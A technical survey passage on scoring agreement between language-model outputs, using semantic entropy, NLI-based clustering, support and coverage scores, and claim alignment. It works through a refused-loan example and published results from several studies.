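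Comparing each text with only one member of a cluster saves a lot of runs. It assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Under the strict rule, a faultless NLI model's judgments would be transitive. Real models sometimes label pairs as equivalent when they are not quite, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters can then depend on the order of the comparisons, though they report no noticeable problem in practice.

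### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. Semantic entropy is the entropy over clusters instead of individual texts:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is a text that the model could produce, and $c$ is a cluster of texts with the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy over the three texts is 0.94. The first two texts mean the same thing, so they form one cluster with probability 0.9, "London" forms another with 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. If "Rome" replaced "It's Paris", the semantic entropy would also be 0.94.

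Nobody can list every text that a model might produce, so researchers estimate the entropy from the sample. The likelihood-weighted form uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues estimated it by averaging over the $|C|$ clusters in the sample:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

They describe this as an unbiased estimator. As printed, however, the formula gives an unlikely cluster as much weight as a likely one. For the clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also criticises the original paper for introducing semantic entropy without proper theoretical grounding, and derives it afresh from the uncertainty measures used for classifiers. Farquhar and colleagues changed the estimator so that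 every cluster counts in proportion to its probability:

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} P(C_i \mid x) \ln P(C_i \mid x), \qquad P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{p(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j} p(C_j \mid x)}$$

The division on the right makes the cluster probabilities add up to one, which is necessary because the text probabilities are corrected for length. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text grows. If every token has a probability of 0.8, an explanation of 30 tokens is about 800 times as probable as one of 60, and its cluster would far outweigh the other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the average log-probability per token. Both explanations then score 0.8, but three such texts in one cluster add up to 2.4, which is not a probability. They concede that the correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

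The count-based form, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, avoids the problem by treating every sample as equally probable. If $n_i$ of the $M$ texts are in cluster $i$, then

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \frac{n_i}{M} \ln \frac{n_i}{M}.$$

The result is 0 if all the texts share one cluster and $\ln M$ if each has its own. The calculation needs only the texts, so it also works for models whose owners don't release token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the weighted form. It is probably the safer choice for explanations, which vary a good deal in length.

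### Tests on questions with short answers

Both papers tested whether high semantic entropy predicts a wrong answer. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of open language models, with up to 30 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, which the model had to answer from memory, and from CoQA, where it had a passage to read. There were about 8,000 questions from each set and ten sampled answers per question. An answer counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer. These are the results for the largest model:

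| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of ordinary entropy, corrected for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of the number of clusters | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average clusters when the answer was correct | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average clusters when the answer was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |

The model's answers did spread over more meanings when it was wrong, but ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, came within 0.03 of semantic entropy on both sets. One reason may be that the reference answers in TriviaQA are mostly single words or very short phrases, which leave little room for paraphrase.

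Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a sampling temperature of 0.5, which gave some variety without too many poor answers. At 1.5, the sampling was more random, and many answers on CoQA were nonsensical mixtures of words from the passage. Semantic entropy then did worse than ordinary entropy because the NLI model could no longer sort the answers reliably.

Farquhar and colleagues tested sentence-length answers, averaging 96 characters, from six models on five sets of questions, including biomedical questions and school arithmetic. They studied what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary because they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the protein KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The two names differ by one letter, so the answers would show almost perfect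 agreement on a measure of word overlap.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The advantage over ordinary entropy was about 0.10, much larger than in 2023, as one would expect if longer answers vary more in wording. If so, grouping by meaning should help even more with explanations, as long as the NLI model can still group them.

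It is less clear that the result can be credited to NLI models. For these answers, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to decide whether one answer entailed another, because its labels agreed well with those of human raters. Their best-known figure therefore comes from an LLM judge applying the definition of mutual entailment. They also measured how well the method detected wrong answers of any kind, using GPT-4 to compare each answer with a reference, so the figure includes consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect.

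### Biographies, one claim at a time

Farquhar and colleagues regard semantic entropy as most natural for sentences that express a single proposition. Longer passages contain many propositions and may agree on only some of them. Simply generating a passage again doesn't help much, because a model that described someone's family the first time may describe their profession the second time. Mündler and colleagues dealt with this problem of keeping a shared subject by having the model fill a gap in a relation.

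Farquhar and colleagues dealt with it by asking questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and then followed these steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, in two batches of three.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
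4. For each question, the count-based formula gives the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim. The value lies between 0 and $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the question gets the maximum.
5. The average over the six questions is the score of the claim.

The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The scores identified the false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true, and better on the whole than asking it after showing it the new answers. The method required 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in total. The main source of errors was the second step, because the generated questions sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim.

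For the refused loan, B's claim that the applicant changed jobs twice might produce the question "How stable is the applicant's employment?" But the answers would measure how firmly the model maintains each claim under questioning, not whether the original explanations agree. They might also include claims about employment that the model would never have given as a reason without being asked.

In the biography test, Farquhar and colleagues used a DeBERTa NLI model, which missed more entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. To compensate, they loosened the rule so that two texts counted as having the same meaning if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

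### The loan under the strict and the looser rule

Among the four loan explanations, B entails A and D entails C, but no two entail each other. Under the strict rule, each explanation therefore has its own cluster, and the count-based entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, the maximum for four texts. Yet all four explain the same refusal, and a loan officer could easily have written both A and B about the same file. The entropy would be the same if the four explanations gave four different figures for the applicant's income, but the contradiction rate does distinguish these two cases.

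The looser rule groups A with B and C with D. Each cluster has half of the texts, and the entropy falls to $\ln 2$, or 0.69. This seems closer to what a reader would say, namely that the model has given two kinds of reason, one about income and one about credit history. (Whether the additional claim in B should count as a difference is a separate question.)

The looser relation is not transitive, however, and the sorting procedure depends on transitivity. Suppose that the model gives a fifth explanation, E: "The applicant's income is too low and the credit history is too short." E entails A and it entails C, so it matches both, but A and C don't match each other. If E arrives last, it joins the cluster of A or of C, whichever came first. Other orders change the entropy as well as the membership:

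| Order of arrival | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | {A, B, E}, {C, D} | 0.67 |
| C, D, A, B, E | {C, D, E}, {A, B} | 0.67 |
| E, A, B, C, D | {E, A, C}, {B}, {D} | 0.95 |
| B, D, A, C, E | {B, A}, {D, C}, {E} | 1.05 |

In the third row, A and C both match E, the cluster's first member, so they are grouped together although they are unrelated to each other. B doesn't match E, so it stays out. In the fourth row, E is compared only with B and D. It is neutral towards B and contradicts D, so it starts its own cluster even though it entails A and C, which are already in the other two. The same five texts, with correct labels, give values from 0.67 to 1.05. Anyone who uses the looser rule should probably shuffle the order several times and report the range, which takes almost no extra computation once the NLI labels exist.

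Another way to remove the dependence on order is to compare every pair, link the pairs that match, and treat each connected group as one cluster. LM-Polygraph, an open software library of uncertainty measures, does this in *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.num_sem_sets*. But this method can put contradictory texts in the same cluster. With the looser rule, B links to A, A to E, E to C and C to D, so all five explanations form one cluster and the entropy is 0, although A and D contradict each other.

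LM-Polygraph also uses a looser rule, which links two texts if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions. Like the SelfCheckGPT formula, this rule leaves out the neutral label, so two unrelated explanations with an entailment probability of 0.02 and a contradiction probability of 0.01 in each direction would count as having the same meaning.

### Graphs that keep the probabilities

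Clusters turn every comparison into a yes or a no, so an entailment probability that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 can merge two clusters. Several later methods keep the probabilities instead. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe one by Lin and colleagues (2024). Each text is a point in a graph, and the link between texts $i$ and $j$ has the weight

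$$w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} + a_{ji}}{2},$$

where $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ji}$ are the entailment probabilities in the two directions. The score comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how strongly the graph holds together. Each separate piece of the graph contributes one eigenvalue of 0, and weak links within a piece produce others not far above it:

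$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_i)$$

The result is a continuous version of the number of clusters. For the loan, let the entailment probability be 1 from B to A, from D to C, and from every text to itself, and 0 otherwise. The links A–B and C–D then have a weight of 0.5. The graph has two separate pieces, each with the eigenvalues 0 and 2/3, so each adds $1 + 1/3$ to the sum and $U$ is 2.67. This value is between the looser rule's two clusters and the strict rule's four, and it doesn't depend on the order of the texts. But the weights are based only on entailment, so the neutral pair A and C and the contradictory pair A and D both get a weight of 0.

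Kernel Language Entropy uses a graph kernel to turn the links into a matrix of similarities between all the texts, then computes an entropy from the whole matrix. Ordinary semantic entropy is a special case of this method. Nguyen (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, uses pairwise similarities and reports better results than semantic entropy on question answering, summarisation and translation with two models. McCabe and colleagues note that both methods are harder to interpret and require the researcher to choose more settings, such as the similarity function and its scale.

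### Small samples miss some meanings

McCabe and colleagues also found that the count-based form is systematically too low for samples of the usual size. The formula leaves out any meaning that didn't occur in the sample, and a rare meaning may not occur in ten samples. They calculate that if the frequencies follow a Zipf pattern (the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on), ten samples can be expected to miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four.

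Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a small catch. The Good–Turing method uses the species that appear only once as a clue to how many remain unseen. If $n$ texts form $k$ clusters and $f_1$ of these contain a single text, the estimated share of the distribution that the sample covers is $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$, and the estimated number of meanings is $k/\hat{C}$. Suppose ten explanations form clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1. The coverage is then 0.8 and the estimated number of meanings is 5, one more than the sample contains. An entropy formula that takes the coverage into account is

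$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of texts in cluster $i$. It raises the entropy in this example from 1.09 to 1.42.

If every text has its own cluster, as the loan explanations do under the strict rule, $f_1$ equals $n$, the coverage is 0, and the estimated number of meanings is undefined. McCabe and colleagues use $U$ in that case and the larger of the two estimates otherwise. They compared the entropies from ten samples with a likelihood-weighted estimate from 100, which stood in for the true value. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error for five models was between 1.64 and 2.04 with the plain count-based formula and between 0.69 and 0.83 with the correction. On HotpotQA, where the models had supporting text, the error was much smaller even without the correction, and for one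 model it only fell from 0.09 to 0.06. The bias is therefore worst when the model's answers vary most in meaning, which is also when a researcher most needs the score. As with the maximum contradiction score, results from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

### Semantic entropy on its own and in combination

Recent results for semantic entropy have been weaker than those of 2023 and 2024. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested it on Mistral-7B's answers to 7,617 questions from seven sets. They put two answers in the same cluster if an NLI model gave entailment a probability of at least 0.5 in both directions. Semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595 for detecting false answers, about the same as Li and colleagues found in OpenHalDet. A classifier that combined 31 features, including semantic entropy, reached 0.812.

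This is again partly because a model can repeat the same mistake. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of a mathematics question on which all the sampled answers agree and are wrong. Bera and colleagues found that Mistral-7B consistently made up answers to unanswerable questions instead of declining to answer. Yes-or-no questions had too few possible answers for entropy to distinguish between cases.

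The gap between 0.595 and 0.812 probably overstates how much the other features add. Bera and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled examples from the same seven sets, while the entropy measure required no training. The combined method scored between 0.54 and 0.75 on the individual sets, with an average of 0.63, all below its overall score. The share of false answers ranged from 27% to 85% between sets, so a classifier can gain a lot overall by recognising which set a question came from. The classifiers for individual sets also had fewer examples to learn from, which may account for some of the difference. The labels are also rough, because an answer counted as false if its sentence vector was not similar enough to that of a reference answer, and this measure can easily miss a wrong date or a missing "not".

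## The view that agreement is the share of claims in common

An explanation usually makes several claims, each a statement that can be true or false on its own. A second explanation may repeat only some of them, so on this view agreement is a matter of degree. To measure it, researchers split both explanations into claims and calculate the share they have in common.

The main argument for this view is that a single label for the whole pair loses most of the information. Suppose a bank's model gives two explanations of ten claims each. Mutual entailment fails whether nine of the claims match or none do, and the contradiction rate is 0 in both cases if the claims that differ are compatible. Counting shared claims gives 90% in the first case and 0% in the second, and it also shows which claim is missing. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), a paper that splits SNLI hypotheses into single facts, divides one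 hypothesis labeled neutral into two facts. The premise entails the first, that a group of swimmers jump into a pool, but doesn't support the second, that the jump occurs during a swim meet, so the neutral label applies only to the second.

### A matrix of sentence pairs

Several scores of this kind go back to research on automatic summaries. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, wanted to detect summaries that go beyond the source document. In their example, an NLI model that received the whole document and the whole summary gave entailment a probability of 0.91, although the last sentence of the summary had no support in the document. Their method works on sentences instead:

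1. Split the document into $M$ sentences and the summary into $N$.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair, with the document sentence as the premise and the summary sentence as the hypothesis. Put the entailment probabilities in a matrix with one row per document sentence and one column per summary sentence.
3. Take the maximum of each column, which is the best support that any document sentence gives to that summary sentence.
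4. Average the maxima.

The example has four document sentences and three summary sentences, which gives these entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

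The column maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.67. Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

Step 3 keeps only one number per column, so a single mistake by the NLI model can make an unsupported sentence look well supported. Laban and colleagues therefore tried a version that uses the whole column. It sorts the probabilities into 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score for the sentence.

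They tested both versions on six datasets of human-labeled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%. The simple version reached 72.1% and the trained one 74.4%, compared with 61.3% for an NLI model given the whole texts.

Splitting accounts for only part of this difference. Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the pieces. With an NLI model trained only on MultiNLI, the simple version's score rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, the score was 72.1% for both whole texts and sentence pairs. A stronger NLI model may therefore gain little accuracy from splitting, though the matrix still shows which sentence lacks support.

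### Support and coverage

A summary needs support in only one direction, since it is meant to leave things out. Two explanations of one decision have equal standing, so it makes sense to compute the score both ways. If $X$ and $Y$ are the claims of the two explanations and $p(y \Rightarrow x)$ is the entailment probability with $y$ as the premise, then

$$\text{support} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \max_{y \in Y} p(y \Rightarrow x), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} p(x \Rightarrow y).$$

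Support is the share of the claims in $X$ that $Y$ entails, and coverage is the share of the claims in $Y$ that $X$ entails. Swapping the two explanations swaps the two scores. With probabilities instead of labels, these are soft shares.

Let $X$ be loan explanation B and $Y$ be A. A supports B's claim about income but not its claim about jobs, so support is 1/2. B covers the only claim in A, so coverage is 1. Their harmonic mean, which many researchers use to combine them, is 0.67. D and C get the same values because C supports one of D's two claims and D covers all of C. The other four pairs score 0 in both directions, so the average harmonic mean over the six pairs is 0.22.

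The pairs that score zero include A and C, which describe different problems, and A and D, which contradict each other. Like mutual entailment, the share of claims in common does not distinguish claims the other explanation leaves out from claims it contradicts, unless the formula also uses the contradiction label.

Mikhailov and colleagues give the NLI model the whole other rationale as the premise instead of taking the maximum over single claims. This allows two sentences to support a claim jointly but makes the premise longer.

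### Entailment among long samples

In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to whole sets of long samples. They asked language models for biographies, which averaged between 206 and 307 words depending on the model. They score each sentence of a response for entailment, with another response as the premise. The score is one minus SelfCheckGPT's contradiction probability, so it also leaves out the neutral label. They average the scores over the sentences of the response, then over all the other responses. They repeat this for every response, average the results and subtract that average from one to get the uncertainty. Since each pair of responses occurs in both orders, the final number combines support and coverage.

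Zhang and colleagues say they chose entailment over contradiction for LUQ because a response can be irrelevant without contradicting anything. But once the neutral label is dropped, the probabilities of entailment and contradiction add up to one, so the choice only reverses the scale. The real difference from SelfCheckGPT is that LUQ compares all the responses with one another, rather than only the main response with the samples.

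To test the score, Zhang and colleagues measured how it correlates with factuality according to FActScore, an automatic tool that splits a text into facts and checks them. A good uncertainty score should be close to −1:

| Model that wrote the biographies | LUQ | SelfCheckGPT with NLI | Number of meaning clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.604 | −0.531 | −0.082 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.713 | −0.651 | −0.119 |
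| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.851 | −0.845 | −0.530 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | −0.738 | −0.703 | −0.257 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.776 | −0.756 | −0.207 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.718 | −0.668 | −0.200 |

The last column is probably the most useful. Sorting whole texts into clusters of equal meaning works tolerably for answers of a few words, but for five of these six models it gives very little information about long ones. Zhang and colleagues report that whole-text comparisons make long responses look too similar. LUQ's lead over SelfCheckGPT is much smaller, and SelfCheckGPT was slightly ahead on rank correlation for Gemini and Tulu.

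Zhang and colleagues also tried two finer versions. Comparing individual sentences with each other and keeping the maximum, as in SummaC, changed the correlation for GPT-3.5 from −0.713 to −0.728. Having ChatGPT first split each response into single facts changed it to −0.756, but they acknowledge that this version may be favoured because FActScore also uses ChatGPT to split texts. As in the earlier tests of sampled text, they tested the scores against truth rather than agreement.

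### Six recommender systems and two rankings

Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, applied support and coverage to explanations. The systems they tested predict how a user will rate a product and write a reason for it. The study checks whether these reasons match those in the user's own review. It does not compare repeated explanations by one system.

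The data came from Amazon reviews in five product categories. The language model Llama-3-8B extracted short statements from each review, each expressing an opinion about one product feature, and labelled them positive, negative or neutral. A rule then joined the statements into a reference explanation. In one example, a review of a sweater yields three statements: the design is really cute, the material feels cheap, and it runs true to size. The extraction drops the remark that the reviewer has shopped with the brand for years. Reviews yielded an average of 4.4 to 5.5 statements, depending on the category.

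Kabongo and Guigue compared each system's statements with the reference in three ways:

- **LLM judge:** Llama-3.1-8B scores each statement against the full text of the other explanation.
- **NLI entailment:** a DeBERTa model scores each statement against every single statement on the other side, and the maximum counts.
- **NLI coherence:** the same, but the score for a pair is the entailment probability minus the contradiction probability, $E - C$, which lies between −1 and 1.

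The average over the system's statements is precision, which corresponds to support, and the average over the reference statements is recall, which corresponds to coverage.

The judge's precision and recall scores were low, with precision ranging from 4.38% to 32.88% and recall from 0.27% to 29.86%. Yet scores on BERTScore, a similarity measure, were between 0.81 and 0.90. The systems had evidently learned to write in the style of the reference explanations without finding the user's reasons.

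Kabongo and Guigue take a negative coherence score to mean more contradiction than entailment. But each statement is given its maximum score against the statements on the other side, so it scores below zero only if contradiction is more probable than entailment against *every* one of them. One neutral statement is enough to bring the score back to about zero. The same contradiction can therefore make the recall negative but leave the precision at zero. Take A as the system's explanation and D as the reference. A's only claim, that the income is too low, contradicts D's first claim (−1) but is neutral towards its second (0), so the maximum, and the precision, is 0. D's claim that the income is high enough can only be compared with A's claim and scores −1, while its claim about credit history scores 0, so the recall is −1/2.

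Coherence recall was nevertheless negative for all six systems in four of the five categories. The lowest value was −0.32, for the system NRT on sports products. NRT's very low recall suggests that it wrote few distinct statements. If so, each reference statement had few chances to be paired with a neutral one, which may partly explain the −0.32.

The less expected finding is that the judge and the NLI model ranked the systems differently. These are the results for mobile phones and accessories:

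| System | LLM judge, precision | NLI entailment, precision | NLI entailment, recall | NLI coherence, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRec | 32.29% | 10.36% | 5.14% | −0.06 |
| Att2Seq | 28.16% | 10.96% | 6.29% | 0.02 |
| CER | 26.03% | 18.78% | 5.77% | 0.11 |
| PETER | 22.41% | 16.17% | 5.09% | 0.08 |
| PEPLER | 21.47% | 22.38% | 6.61% | 0.14 |
| NRT | 11.07% | 24.80% | 3.67% | 0.16 |

XRec, the only system built on a large language model, ranks first in precision when scored by the judge and last when scored by the NLI model. NRT, one of the older systems, does the reverse. The rank correlation between the two precision columns is −0.94. This case is extreme, and for toys the correlation is 0.60. But in four of the five categories, XRec had the highest precision from the judge and the lowest from the NLI model.

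Kabongo and Guigue attribute the difference to context, because the judge received the whole explanation while the NLI model received one statement at a time. This is plausible because a statement such as "good value" may follow from remarks about quality and price together but from neither alone. They also suggest that a system can inflate its precision by repeating a few statements that are common in the data, which would favor NRT. However, that should also have raised NRT's precision with the judge, where NRT ranked last. The study changed both the scorer and the amount of context, so it cannot separate their effects. Running the NLI model on the full explanation, or the judge on single statements, would separate them. Kabongo and Guigue found the judge's results more stable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong, and they report no human ratings against which to check the two rankings.

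### Matching claims one to one and in order

With a maximum, several claims can match the same claim on the other side, and their order has no effect. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter comparison for solutions to mathematics problems. It is one part of a larger score:

1. Sample 16 solutions and keep those that reach the most common answer. This holds the decision fixed, as when a model explains one refusal several times.
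2. Split each solution into an ordered list of claims, with numbers, units and variable names in a standard form.
3. Use an NLI model to calculate the distance between any two claims $c$ and $c'$:

$$d(c, c') = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(c \Rightarrow c') + p(c' \Rightarrow c)\right]$$

4. Align the two lists. Each claim can have at most one partner, the partners must come in the same order in both lists, and a claim without a partner costs 1. Take the cheapest alignment and divide its cost by the length of the longer list.
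5. Average the distances over all pairs of solutions. One minus this average is the stability.

Suppose one explanation of the refused loan is that the income is too low, the applicant changed jobs twice and the credit history is too short. Another is that the applicant doesn't earn enough and the credit history covers only eight months. If the two income claims entail each other with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the distance between them is 1 − 0.925, or 0.075. For credit history, "only eight months" entails "too short" with a probability of 0.85, but the reverse probability is only 0.05, so the distance is 0.55. The claim about jobs has no match and adds 1, which brings the total to 1.625. Dividing by the three claims gives a distance of 0.54 and a stability of 0.46.

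The formula counts a more specific version of a claim as about half a match, which seems reasonable. It also penalises repetition. If one explanation makes the income claim in three different ways and another makes it once, support and coverage are both 1, but the distance is 2/3. Contradictory claims have a distance of about 1, the same as unrelated ones.

The rule about order has a more serious effect. Suppose one explanation gives low income and then short credit history as reasons, and another gives the same two reasons in reverse. If the income claims are paired, the credit claims cannot be, because the two links would cross. Each unpaired credit claim then adds 1, for a total of 2. Pairing the claims in the order they appear also gives 2, since the claims in each pair are unrelated. Dividing by two gives a distance of 1, the maximum, although the explanations have identical content.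 Order often matters in a derivation because one step depends on another, but in a list of reasons for a refusal it is mostly a matter of style, unless the writer puts the main reason first.

Shukla and colleagues propose this score and plan to study it on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, but report no results. They also concede that two different proofs can support the same answer, in which case low stability does not indicate a fault.

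### The size and weight of a claim

All of these scores depend on what counts as one claim. If loan explanation B is treated as a single claim, its support from A is 0, because A doesn't entail the part about jobs. If B is split into two claims, the support is 1/2. If the second claim is split further (the applicant changed jobs, did so twice, and did so this year), the support falls to 1/4. Language models also make mistakes when they split text, but the score would vary even if they made none.

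Detailed instructions at least make the choice consistent. A prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), which splits items from the e-SNLI dataset into claims, defines a claim as the smallest self-contained assertion that matters to the formal version of the argument. The prompt excludes narrative colour and restatements within a sentence, but it treats each sentence separately, so a claim repeated in a later sentence counts again. If B stated the low income in three sentences and the job changes in one, its support from A would rise from 1/2 to 3/4. Anyone comparing explanations should probably remove repeated claims first, unless the repetition is meant to show emphasis.

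A plain average also gives every claim the same weight, whether it is the main reason or an afterthought. A weighted version of support is easy to write:

$$\text{support}_w = \frac{\sum_{x \in X} w_x \max_{y \in Y} p(y \Rightarrow x)}{\sum_{x \in X} w_x}$$

If low income has a weight of 0.9 in B and the job changes have 0.1, the support from A is 0.9 instead of 0.5. But the weights are hard to determine. The order of the claims is a weak clue, and asking the model for weights produces another explanation that could be inconsistent. Li also questions numerical weights in general, because a feature's importance can depend on the other features. Changing jobs twice may count against an applicant only when the income is already low, so no fixed weight would be right for it.

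Measuring agreement by the share of matching claims gives a contradiction no more weight than an omission. If nine claims out of ten match, support is 90% whether the tenth contradicts the other explanation or is just absent from it. By contrast, *EdgeJury* (2026), which checks the claims in one model's answer against answers from other models, marks a claim as contradicted if even one answer contradicts it, however many support it. For summaries, Laban and colleagues found that scoring by the worst-supported sentence was less accurate than averaging, at 68.8% against 72.1%. But their test used entailment probabilities, which penalise any unsupported sentence, so the result doesn't show whether a contradiction should outweigh nine matching claims.

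## Whether extra detail counts as disagreement

The three views first differ on how to treat explanations labelled neutral. Explanation B of the refused loan repeats A's claim that the income is too low and adds that the applicant changed jobs twice. A and B agree if only contradiction counts as disagreement, but not if agreement requires mutual entailment, because A doesn't entail the job changes. Counting shared claims gives partial agreement.

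A and C are also neutral, but in both directions, because they name different problems. Some researchers separate this case from that of A and B by accepting entailment in one direction. For instance, *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, which keeps the higher of the two entailment probabilities, describes its score as a measure of compatibility rather than strict equivalence. The rules give these results:

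| Pair | Only contradiction is disagreement | Mutual entailment | Entailment in one direction | Shared claims (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (B adds a claim) | agree | differ | agree | 0.67 |
| A and C (different problems) | agree | differ | differ | 0 |
| A and D (conflict over income) | disagree | differ | differ | 0 |

### Reasons for and against ignoring detail

The best reason to ignore extra detail is that an explanation's length often has little to do with the decision. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, a prompt that led to longer rationales almost halved support.

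On the other hand, an added claim can change what the reader learns. An applicant who reads A may expect a higher salary to be enough, but has less reason to expect this after reading B. Someone who asks for the reason and hears only one will usually assume there are no other important ones. If A is read this way, it disagrees slightly with B about whether income alone explains the refusal. NLI models are unlikely to detect this disagreement because it depends on what A omits.

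Counting claims is a reasonable compromise, as long as the researcher reports support and coverage separately. For A and B the values are 1/2 and 1, which shows that one explanation contains the other. Their harmonic mean, 0.67, doesn't show this, because two explanations that each make three claims and share two of them also score 0.67.

Accepting entailment in one direction probably comes closest to how most readers would judge these pairs. But it penalizes neither extra detail nor vagueness. For example, "There was a problem with the applicant's finances" follows from A, so it gets full marks, although it would be nearly useless to the applicant.

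### Short and long versions of a correct answer

All these rules assume that an NLI model responds predictably to extra detail. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi tested this in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, which separates the operator from the aggregator. They argue that the operator is what limits the results, but that researchers have mostly worked on new aggregators and borrowed their operators, such as NLI models, from other tasks.

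For each of 1,000 factual questions, they sampled 20 answers from a language model, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. One pair consists of "Charles Darwin." and a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The entailment probability, averaged over both directions and all pairs, was 0.29. An encoder they trained gave the same pairs a similarity of 0.80.

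Hoche and colleagues call these pairs equivalent by construction and attribute the low score to the extra detail in the longer answer. Given the question, the long answer about Darwin entails the short one, but the short one does not entail the date, so a perfect NLI model would give this pair about 0.5. An average of 0.29 means that the average entailment probabilities in the two directions add up to 0.58, so the long answers entailed the short ones with an average probability of at most 0.58. The extra detail can explain a drop from 1 to 0.5, but the further drop to 0.29 must have another cause.

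A likely cause is that answers such as "Charles Darwin" are not complete sentences, while NLI models are trained mostly on complete sentences. In another test, Hoche and colleagues paired correct sentences such as "The capital of France is Paris" with the bare reference answer, "Paris". The sentence adds nothing in the context of the question, yet the NLI score was 0.27, and their own encoder scored only 0.57. This problem should be smaller for explanations, which are usually complete sentences.

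It is also debatable whether the pairs are equivalent. They are if only the book's authorship matters, but if everything the text says matters, the date is a further claim and the NLI model is right not to infer it. The test therefore can't settle whether extra detail *should* count as disagreement, though it does show how badly the strict rule works for anyone who wants to ignore such detail.

Results on the TriviaQA quiz questions suggest how much this matters. Hoche and colleagues placed no limit on the length or form of the answers, and semantic entropy with an NLI model had an average AUROC of 0.577 for detecting wrong ones. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (*Embedding Semantic Entropy*, 2026) asked for answers "as briefly as possible", and semantic entropy reached 0.791 with one model and 0.784 with another. The language models and the number of samples also differed, so length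 may not explain the whole gap. Still, explanations resemble the unrestricted answers more than the brief ones.

### Comparing sentence vectors instead

If NLI models penalise differences in length and form, one alternative is to encode each text separately as a vector and compare the two vectors, as a bi-encoder does. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

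Similar vectors don't guarantee compatible texts. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model replace the key fact in each with a plausible wrong one, such as "Alfred Wallace" for "Charles Darwin", while keeping the sentence structure. An ordinary sentence encoder gave these contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91, but gave only 0.36 to the correct sentences and their matching bare reference answers, apparently because it responds to shared wording and form.

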